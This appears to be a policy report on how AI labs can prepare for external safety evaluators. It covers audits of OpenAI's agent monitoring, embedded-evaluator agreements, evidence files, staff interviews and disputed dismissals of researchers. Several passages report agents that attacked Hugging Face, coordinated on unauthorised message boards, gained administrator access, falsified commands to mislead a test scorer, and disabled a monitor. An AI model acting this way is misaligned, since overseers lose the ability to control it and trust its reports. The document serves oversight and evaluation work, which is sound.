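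A security barrier failed in May while attackers were probing METR's public systems, possibly to gain access to advanced models. METR had accidentally put some output from sensitive models into a database meant only for less sensitive material. A bug in a public tool could have let an outsider read the unpublished data. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had exploited it.

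METR afterwards tightened its rules on keeping data and keys on personal devices, added spending alerts where it could, and separated its public applications from its internal systems. It also hired a head of security. A lab can reasonably ask about such measures before it shares sensitive material. The lab can help by labelling sensitive files clearly and by issuing keys that expire and that trigger an alert when use is unusually high. METR notified the developer whose credits the attackers had stolen, and an access agreement should require both sides to give such notice.

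Hosting removes some security risks because the data stays on the lab's computers. It doesn't protect against an evaluator who carelessly shares a password or talks about a confidential project at a conference. A lab can fairly require training and background checks, but if it demands much more of evaluators than of employees with the same access, it should be able to explain why.

### The METR and Redwood review at OpenAI

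METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried out a review under such an arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The review was separate from the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the review as a pilot to stress-test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misaligned behaviour.

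METR sent David Rein and Redwood sent Adam Kaufman. Rein had done similar work before. According to METR (2026), he had recently spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's agent-monitoring and security systems, with substantial access and with staff available to answer his questions.

At OpenAI, the two mainly wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and find out whether an agent could disable or subvert it. They could not have learned what share of a model's work a monitor covers by querying the model from outside. OpenAI gave them access to its internal codebase, the monitors' instructions and configuration, and internal documentation. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

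In return, they accepted close physical control. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and that they used OpenAI devices, which never left the premises. This greatly reduced the chance that code would leak. But they could examine the evidence only while in the building, and OpenAI presumably kept the machines containing their working notes. These conditions were tolerable for a code review, but escorts would be a greater obstacle in an investigation that depended on employees speaking in confidence.

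Rein and Kaufman found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. OpenAI said it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

The public received much less, because METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could state that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, but the October summary gave readers no such assurance.

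OpenAI had good reason to keep the details of unpatched faults private, since an attacker, or perhaps a misaligned agent, could use them. That is a weaker reason for preventing the evaluators from saying that a redaction exists or how much it matters. The evaluators knew what OpenAI had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system while Rein and Kaufman were testing it, so they assessed it as it had existed on and before 21 July. The fixed date ensured that both sides were discussing the same version and kept half-finished improvements from masking existing faults. But they did not publish their summary until 22 October, when that version was three months old, so the summary does not show how well the expanded system works. Another lab in this position could preserve a copy of the system on the first day, keep a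 list of later changes, and invite the evaluators back to test the new version and the repairs.

### Promises of employee-like access

In September, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators access "comparable to an employee's" (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Under the pledge, they will be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and speak directly to employees. They are also to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

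Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead this work. It will test models and their safeguards and conduct alignment assessments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the partnership isn't exclusive, and Anthropic planned to name more evaluators.

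Anthropic acknowledged that many details were still open and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In its September announcement, it stated its intent and named a partner, but outsiders could not yet compare the promise with a set of access terms.

Sam Altman had also promised "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI published enough detail to make that comparison. OpenAI, Apollo Research and Transluce each described the agreements, and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted many of the terms in his newsletter, thezvi. They differ considerably between the four evaluators:

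| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Resources | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Four months, with six people | At first, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
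| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its own tests may have missed | First phase covers that one run | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records | OpenAI says reports will follow |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, the tests and their results, and documents behind OpenAI's safety arguments | Transluce controls the text but may not publish results on internal-only models |
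| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, in order to find and correct unwanted behaviour | A continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, and Goodfire's own analysis software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings as it goes |

METR can set its own priorities and adjust its experiments within the agreed run and access. The other evaluators also have well-defined subjects, and a small team with one question may learn more than a large team told to look at everything. But each favourable result would support only a narrow claim. If METR found no serious misalignment in the largest run, OpenAI could not fairly cite that as evidence about its other models.

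OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope. OpenAI and Transluce intend their follow-up in early 2027 to cover more models, give Transluce deeper access to the tests, and let it examine both the quality of the tests and how their results affect decisions to release a model.

### The dispute over the November terms

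Critics judged the agreements against Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz pointed to the short pilots, the limits on whom evaluators could talk to and the lack of access to internal messages. He also noted that none of the four assessments would address whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called METR's task extremely narrow but thought the agreements were a reasonable first step.

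Mother Jones objected to OpenAI's control over the process, arguing that in an independent investigation the company would not decide much of what evaluators examine or give each of them different terms. Unequal terms can be reasonable because different questions require different access, but they are a fault if a lab gives the least access to the evaluator most likely to find a problem. Outsiders can judge this only if they know what each evaluator requested, so Transluce's plan to publish its refused requests will help.

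Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, said he had seen outside auditors bargaining with the company over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three criticised the November terms. They may hold a grievance against the company, but they had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation and had seen how OpenAI dealt with outside researchers.

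OpenAI said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. Its spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time and to share what it learned. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI's list of shared resources, which ITPro quoted, includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, but each evaluator receives only what she and OpenAI have agreed her assessment needs.

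There is no standard, as Anthropic also pointed out. That helps explain why the first agreements are cautious, but it is a weaker explanation for why they fall short of Altman's promise, which didn't mention such limits. "Employee-like" is also ambiguous, because an ordinary employee may not be able to open every file in the company. METR's October definition is more usable: independent experimenters should ideally have the same codebase and infrastructure access as an employee studying similar questions. The July review came fairly close to that level of access for code and documents, although OpenAI escorted the reviewers. OpenAI had therefore already shown that it could give a small team broad access to sensitive systems. The November agreements involve more people for longer, which increases the security risk and may justify some extra limits, but METR still received a narrower scope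 than it had proposed.

### Money and independence

An evaluator with excellent access may still hesitate to criticise a company whose business she needs. On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter about this problem. *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, in The Straits Times, reported that they wanted embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no evaluator should accept payment that depends on its findings.

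Anthropic is funding Accenture's evaluation work directly, which the letter's minimum conditions do not forbid. Anthropic justified this by citing the urgency of the work and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture earns much of its income by helping businesses and governments use AI, so the condition on other business is harder for it to meet than for a small nonprofit. Anthropic and Accenture could help outsiders judge whether Accenture meets that condition by publishing the value of all dealings between them, including any unrelated to evaluation.

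Goodfire's independence is also in question. It is using its own commercial software inside OpenAI, and its main readers there will be OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compared the arrangement to contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but on these terms it is closer to specialist help than to an independent check. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments do include a section on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict when someone may move to a job that creates a conflict.

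METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic was discussing having METR pay for its own part of the work. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also depends on labs for access and sometimes for computing, such as the free credits that attackers stole in March. A lab could punish an unwelcome report by refusing the next request for either, even if payment never depended on the findings. The lab can reduce that pressure by committing the access and computing for the entire engagement before the first test, and by agreeing not to withdraw them because of the findings.

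## Preparing documents and records

An evidence file is an organised set of records that lets an evaluator trace each of a lab's claims to the material that supports, limits or contradicts it. For most labs it would be an index to records that stay in their existing systems. Without such a file, an evaluator may spend much of a two-week visit finding out which documents exist.

### Four kinds of information

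*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information an internal auditor needs into four kinds, taken from earlier work on reviews of labs' safety frameworks. An outside evaluator needs much the same material.

| Kind | Examples | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, the safety framework | Who is responsible for a decision, and what the lab intends | Whether anyone acts as intended |
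| Procedural | Operating procedures, system documentation, test methods | Whether a safeguard is well designed | Whether staff follow the procedure |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, walkthroughs of a process | How people use or bypass a safeguard in practice | Failures that nobody noticed |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, code, model weights | How models and automated safeguards behaved | Whether managers made sound decisions about them |

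Structural documents, such as policies and risk registers, are the easiest to hand over but the weakest evidence on their own. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but it had not fixed known weaknesses in its software, and attackers used them. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, but auditors who looked at the work itself found that staff systematically failed to follow them. An evaluator who read only the two companies' policies would have missed both problems.

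Less sensitive documents can be enough to answer a narrow question. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to a dangerous level of capability. METR had descriptions of the method but no access to the model's weights, so it could judge the method but not confirm the results.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors review structural documents through ordinary corporate access and the most sensitive technical material in a clean room, an isolated environment from which nobody can export data. They want auditors to offer only "limited assurance" if a lab can't provide technical information even there, and to explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

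### Building the file

The lab should start by listing the claims it wants the evaluation to support, including those it has already made in public. Each claim needs a date, a named system and an employee who can answer questions about it. For example, an evaluator can check the claim "Since 1 September, the filter has screened every customer request to this model", but "Our safeguards are robust" is too vague to check.

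The lab should link each claim to the specific records that support it. A link to a folder of 4,000 files is little help, and a slide that summarises a log is weaker evidence than the log. If the lab includes only some of the relevant records, it should state how many exist and how it chose these. Fifty transcripts picked at random from 10,000 support a different conclusion from fifty that an engineer found interesting.

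The lab should record contrary evidence, such as failed tests, incidents, exceptions to a rule and objections from staff, in the same entry as the evidence for the claim. Employees who believe a claim may not think to look for evidence against it, so the lab should ask someone else to argue against the claim. Gomez and colleagues propose, for example, searching board and committee minutes for a release that went ahead despite an unresolved safety concern. If the lab thinks some contrary evidence is mistaken, it can attach an explanation and leave the record in place.

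Next, the lab should save a fixed copy of each document, setting and piece of code as it stood on an agreed date, though the working system can keep changing. Both sides can later confirm that they have the same version by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the files. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. They cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a year-old test may describe a model three releases back.

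The lab should stop deleting records as soon as it expects an evaluation, before it starts collecting them. This includes turning off automatic deletion scripts, disappearing chat messages and the overwriting of backups. In a sample audit finding by Gomez and colleagues, investigators cannot work out what caused an incident because the company's standard retention schedule has already purged the conversations they need. Privacy law may still require the lab to erase some personal data, and other laws may require it to keep certain documents for years. The lab's lawyers should settle these conflicts at the start and keep a record of what the lab deletes, when and why.

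After the freeze date, corrections should go in as new versions, each with a date, an author and a reason. The old versions should stay available, because silent changes would destroy the document's history. OpenAI revised its public account of the Hugging Face break-in, for instance to report limited use of four accounts on outside services. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog post, argues that such revisions are not failures in themselves, because a dated correction preserves what an organisation knew and why it changed its account.

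Finally, the lab should include a list of gaps in the file. For each gap, it should state which claim is affected and whether the record never existed, was lost, was deleted on schedule or is being withheld, because an evaluator will draw different conclusions from each. If nobody ever logged a system's activity, the lab has a fault to fix, whereas if the lab is withholding existing logs, the evaluator can ask for another way to check the claim.

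### A worked claim: "All internal agents are monitored"

Suppose a lab wants to tell an evaluator that its "internal agents" are "monitored". It first has to decide what those terms mean. "Internal agents" might include those in training and testing, or only those that help engineers with daily work. "Monitored" might mean that the lab saves a log, that another model reads the log, or that a person responds to alerts. Assume the lab means that an automated monitor reads every agent run on its computers, including tests, and alerts a person to anything suspicious.

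Its evidence file might contain the following, with invented figures:

| Evidence | Kind | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A policy requires every team to use the monitor | Structural | Supports the lab's intention only |
| The monitor's documentation lists the systems it connects to | Procedural | Supports the design, but cannot reveal a system missing from the list |
| In one week the computing system started 40,000 agent runs, and the monitor's log contains 38,800 | Technical | Defeats "all"; supports 97 per cent coverage that week |
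| The 1,200 missing runs all come from one team's hacking tests | Technical | Makes the gap more serious, because those agents may be the most dangerous |
| Staff imitated misbehaviour in 20 runs; the monitor flagged 17, and a person opened 14 of the alerts within a day | Operational | Qualifies the claim that alerts reach someone |
| An incident report describes an agent that disabled its monitor for six hours | Operational | Defeats the claim for those six hours |

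The comparison between the two counts is the most useful entry because the computing system lists runs independently of the monitor. If the lab had counted runs from the monitor's own log, it would have found 100 per cent coverage no matter how many runs the monitor had missed.

The lab could now replace its claim that "all internal agents are monitored" with a less impressive one that an evaluator could confirm: in that week the monitor read 97 per cent of agent runs, it did not cover one team's hacking tests, it flagged 17 of 20 trial runs, and a person opened 14 of those 17 alerts within a day. The lab should mention the disabled monitor alongside this claim, and connect the hacking tests to the monitor before claiming full coverage.

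A file on monitoring should give the time of each warning sign, the time someone read it and the time anyone acted, because even complete coverage does not ensure a prompt response. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's own report on the break-in, which made clear that the company's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. An internal tool raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day, about a week after the attack peaked, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

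### Internal audit as a rehearsal

Banks and listed companies typically have an internal audit team that checks the company's controls and reports to the board instead of to the managers it examines. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that the assurance obtained by frontier labs covered company-wide controls or compliance with the labs' own safety frameworks.

An internal audit can also serve as a rehearsal for an outside one. The auditors would take a claim from the evidence file and try to verify it with only the access that the evaluator will have, noting each time they needed a colleague to find or explain something. They should look separately at whether a control is well designed and whether it works in practice. Several tests that Gomez and colleagues list would suit a rehearsal:

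- Find a documented case in which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision.
- Confirm that the model the lab released is the same version that it tested for safety.
- Check whether past incidents led to changes in the model, its safeguards or company policy.

Even a rapid review of one subject usually takes six to eight weeks, and a sample plan in the paper allots 100 days to auditing the tests for dangerous hacking ability. The auditors should not examine controls they recently helped build. Outsiders may still see the audit as the lab "marking its own homework", so bringing in outside specialists for parts of it can make it more credible.

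The lab should show the evaluator what its internal rehearsal audit found and what the lab fixed. Once the lab knows about a material fault, withholding it would be concealment under the knowledge and disclosure tests. An undisclosed repair can also mislead the evaluator. If the lab connected the missing hacking tests to its monitor last Tuesday, she will find full coverage and may assume that it has existed all year. She needs to know when the lab found the fault, how long it lasted, what the lab changed and who checked the change.

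Internal auditors may write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their work, and lawyers may worry that a written finding will be used in a lawsuit. A lab can reduce both problems by sharing a register of findings and fixes without the interview notes behind them, provided the register includes unresolved findings. If evaluators treat a long register as a worse sign than a short one, labs will have a reason to look less hard for faults.

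### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how outsiders worked with records that a lab had selected. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

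The seven agreed questions were which models took part in the attack, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking contributed to it. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated.

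OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026) and Forlini both give the period as 7 to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the researchers could not investigate either activity.

Their main evidence was the contents of one such message board and a set of transcripts, each recording the reasoning and actions of a single agent. OpenAI supplied these in stages:

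| Visit | Transcripts | Message board records | How complete the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries; the full 1.2 million arrived late on the last day | Unknown, so the researchers drew no confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | 1.2 million entries | Roughly 30 per cent of the relevant agent activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries | A little over 90 per cent of agent activity on the board |

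The researchers discovered the gap by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, got the figure of roughly 30 per cent, and invited the researchers back to see a fuller set. There they traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent, though a few of those matches were only probable. If 5 per cent of the messages had come from agents outside the set, the chance of tracing at least 99 would have been about 4 per cent.

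OpenAI chose the first transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. This was a sensible way to begin its own inquiry, but it left the outside researchers unable to tell how much they were missing. OpenAI chose most of the final set with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The researchers could understand this rule and had proposed a similar one themselves.

In the larger set, at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, also contained commands or results that agents had falsified, apparently to mislead the test's automated scorer. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The researchers found only small, obvious experiments in falsification, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not rule out changes to the message board, because agents had gained administrator access to the system behind it by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy it until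 the 20th. After an incident, a lab should therefore copy the records at once to a place its agents cannot reach. Tamper-evident logs would make later changes easier to detect.

AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and the same model ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR reports no specific instance of the model lying, but the researchers were not confident they would have noticed. They ran 12 searches for particular kinds of behaviour across the full set and had no time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

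The other roughly 95 per cent of the agents were instances of an unreleased research model, which the researchers could not query. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers had no access either. This had an obvious safety reason, but it meant that nobody on the team could test how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances. METR had said in July that a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Of these, the three researchers had the interviews and, by the end, nearly complete transcripts.

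OpenAI could redact the report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, and the researchers marked where they paraphrased others. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. The researchers stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, they had considered the risk of discouraging other labs from inviting outsiders in.

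Critics thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow for an incident of this size. Some refused to call the report independent because OpenAI controlled the redactions and could decline to admit the same people next time. In OpenAI's favour, it twice extended the researchers' access, and its own analysis confirmed that the first transcripts were badly incomplete. But it did not extend the period under review or add to the questions, so the researchers never examined what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

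## Preparing staff to speak with evaluators

An evaluator can rarely tell from records which alerts engineers have learned to ignore, or what they stopped writing down, so she has to talk to the engineers. Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". In the worked example of the monitored agents, an engineer on the hacking team could have told the evaluator in a sentence that the monitor missed the team's tests.

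Employees need some preparation before they speak with evaluators. Without it, a cautious engineer may refuse to answer harmless questions, and a talkative one may reveal a customer's data. But managers can also use this preparation to teach employees what to hide.

### Briefing and coaching

A lab briefs employees by explaining how an interview will work and leaving the answers to them. If it supplies the answers or discourages employees from disclosing something, it is coaching them.

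A briefing should cover the scope of the evaluation, what is confidential, and what to do when the evaluator asks for it. It should also explain how to correct a mistake after the interview and tell employees that they may say "I do not know". People who feel they must answer tend to guess, and an evaluator may record an engineer's guess as the company's position.

Suppose an evaluator is about to ask a team how the lab monitors its internal agents. A manager who is briefing the team might write:

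> She is looking at how we monitor internal agents. You can tell her anything about that, including what has gone wrong. If she asks for customer data, say that it is confidential and send me the request. If you don't know something, say so. If you later realise you got something wrong, write to her directly.

A manager who is coaching the team might write:

> She is looking at how we monitor internal agents. Our line is that every production agent is covered. There's no need to bring up the May outage, since we fixed it. If you aren't sure about something, say that the monitoring team is confident in the system.

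The second message is coaching even if every statement in it is true, because the manager has given staff a line to repeat, discouraged them from mentioning an outage, and encouraged them to offer reassurance instead of saying "I do not know."

Coaching also makes several interviews little more informative than one. Suppose five engineers know about a fault, and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of them mentions it is only about 8 per cent, so if the evaluator hears of no fault, that is fairly good evidence that there isn't one. If a manager has persuaded all five not to mention any fault, the evaluator will hear of none whether or not one exists.

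Some kinds of preparation could either improve or distort what staff tell evaluators. An engineer who rereads an incident report before an interview will probably get the dates right, but may also repeat the report's explanation instead of relying on her own memory. The lab can address this by giving the evaluator the same report and disclosing who has read it. Practice interviews are useful when a colleague points out that an explanation is hard to follow, but they become coaching when the colleague wants a different answer.

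A lab that wants useful interviews should tell employees they may volunteer anything relevant. Lawyers often advise witnesses to answer only the question asked, which makes sense in a lawsuit, where the other side has its own lawyers and can demand documents. But an evaluator who has been at the lab for a week may not know enough to ask the right question, so the same advice can leave her unaware of a material fact.

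The simplest safeguard is to put the briefing in writing and give the evaluator a copy. Managers are less likely to write "there's no need to bring up the May outage" if they know the evaluator will read it. They could still say it in person, so the evaluator should also ask employees what preparation they received.

### How interview conditions shape the evidence

The outside teams that reviewed OpenAI in the summer of 2026 each interviewed about a dozen people at most. With so few interviews, what an evaluator learns depends a good deal on who chooses the employees. Suppose 4 of the 40 people on a team know that a monitor often fails at weekends. If the lab picks five people, it can leave out all four, perhaps only because it prefers senior staff. If the evaluator draws five names at random, she has a 43 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the four, and drawing ten names raises the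 chance to 70 per cent.

If the evaluator selects people at random, most of them may know little about her question. She will usually do better to interview the specialists the lab suggests, add some people she picks from the organisation chart, and ask everyone she meets who else she should see.

A manager who sits in on an interview can correct technical errors immediately, but employees are unlikely to criticise a decision in front of the person who made it. The evaluator could interview managers and employees together about how the system works, then interview employees privately about how well it performs. Her report should state who attended each interview, because a team's praise for its monitoring is weaker evidence if its manager was present.

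Notes and recordings protect employees from misquotation and let them correct errors. But if the lab gets a copy, employees are also speaking to their employer, and a manager can use one person's answers to prepare the next person. A reasonable compromise is for the evaluator to keep the notes, let each employee check their own part, and send the lab a list of factual points without names, though in a team of three this may not hide who said what.

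Unscheduled conversations matter because evaluators mostly use scheduled interviews to ask about things they already suspect. Over lunch, an employee may complain about a tool the evaluator has never heard of. Such remarks can be outdated or second-hand, so evaluators should treat them as leads to check. The lab may reasonably worry that casual talk will reveal unrelated secrets, but it can tell staff which subjects to avoid instead of banning these conversations.

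### Apollo's terms for talking to OpenAI staff

In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires evaluators to have "employee-equivalent access". Employees can normally ask whichever colleague seems likely to know the answer. Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI gives its six evaluators much less freedom to do this.

Apollo's evaluators may discuss confidential subjects only with employees on a list authorised by OpenAI, and formal conversations must go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Apollo can suggest people for the list, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported. OpenAI also told Boise State Public Radio that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on it.

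Pre-approval limits how many people share secrets with outsiders, and approved employees don't have to guess whether they may talk. But a problem could stay hidden if only someone off the list knows about it. Apollo can ask for that person if it has a reason to, but it may not know that the person exists or has relevant information. Readers could judge the list better if Apollo published how many people it proposed and how many OpenAI accepted.

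If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This protects OpenAI against an employee who misunderstands the agreement or wants to use the evaluators to leak something unrelated. But an employee might approach Apollo because managers have ignored a warning, and under this rule OpenAI would probably learn who it was before Apollo heard the warning. This seems to be the staff-contact term most likely to keep people quiet. OpenAI could soften it by having Apollo notify someone outside the employee's chain of management, or by asking only for the subject of the conversation and not the employee's name.

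According to the terms quoted on thezvi, Apollo also can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This prevents an offhand remark or a mistaken memory from appearing in a report as a fact about the company. It gives employees some protection too, and they may speak more freely if they know that Apollo won't publish what they say without confirmation.

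Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for three days in September. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this, or look for a three-day gap in the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declined and the logs were missing or outside the agreed access, Apollo could not publish what the engineer had said. It could still say that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how that limited its conclusions. Readers would learn that evidence was missing, but probably not that a monitor had been off.

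Such a refusal counts as open under the tests for concealment, at least towards Apollo. How much the public can infer from it depends on OpenAI's reason, which might be that the engineer was wrong, that nobody could establish what had happened, or that the fact was true but sensitive. The agreement would be more informative if it required OpenAI to give its reason, since readers might otherwise imagine either a harmless mistake or a serious failure.

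Apollo Research's right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work is valuable. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. The two evaluators who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in July had no comparable right to disclose redactions.

Access to staff also depends on the scope of the assessment, which OpenAI and Apollo publicly disagreed about in early December. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and objected to an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. He said the evaluators had contact with staff and had transcripts and monitors from OpenAI's largest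 training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more.

Infobae reported that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders could not tell where the limit was. If Meinke is right, the narrower scope would also be a problem for interviews. One of the four claims Apollo is assessing is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The best witnesses would be the engineers who use the models every day, who may not have worked on the training run. Von Arx's group, Nightingale, predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

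The other three evaluators may have less contact with employees. Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Her count fits OpenAI's published descriptions, in which OpenAI promises "researchers who can provide context" to Apollo and Transluce but doesn't mention this for METR or Goodfire. But OpenAI's general statement, which ITPro quoted, lists discussions with the responsible researchers and engineers among the resources that evaluators may receive.

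### The October 2026 dismissals

Six weeks before it announced these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had parted with three people, without naming them. It said its investigation found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The conduct included work involving an outside evaluator. A spokesperson told CNBC (2026) that the violations concerned "accessing and handling" sensitive information, so OpenAI may have objected to what the researchers looked at as well as what they shared.

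The researchers gave their side on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said the company did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

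Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

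OpenAI's research leaders replied the following day in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They added that OpenAI would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and that many of its researchers already worked productively with outside safety organisations. They wrote that they generally keep employment matters private, and they did not say what information was involved.

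Nobody outside the dispute can yet judge who is right. OpenAI has asked the public to trust the results of its investigation, but it has not publicly identified the information, the people who received it or the rule each researcher broke. It is also unclear whether a manager had approved the exchanges, whether the recipients were already bound to keep the material secret, and how OpenAI has treated other employees who did something similar. Korbak's account of what the company told him is first-hand, but his explanation of its motive is an inference.

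Both accounts could also be partly true. An employee may have broken a rule on handling information, but if the company overlooks the same breach in others, he may have lost his job mainly because his criticism annoyed someone. The messages, the written policy and the company's treatment of similar cases would help settle this. An independent reviewer could examine all of them without publishing any secrets.

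Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, which counts against that fear, although the agreement was narrow.

### The chilling effect

Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking if they don't know what the dismissed person did wrong. OpenAI and the researchers agree that at least some of the three cases involved dealings with an outside evaluator. A colleague who hears only this may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

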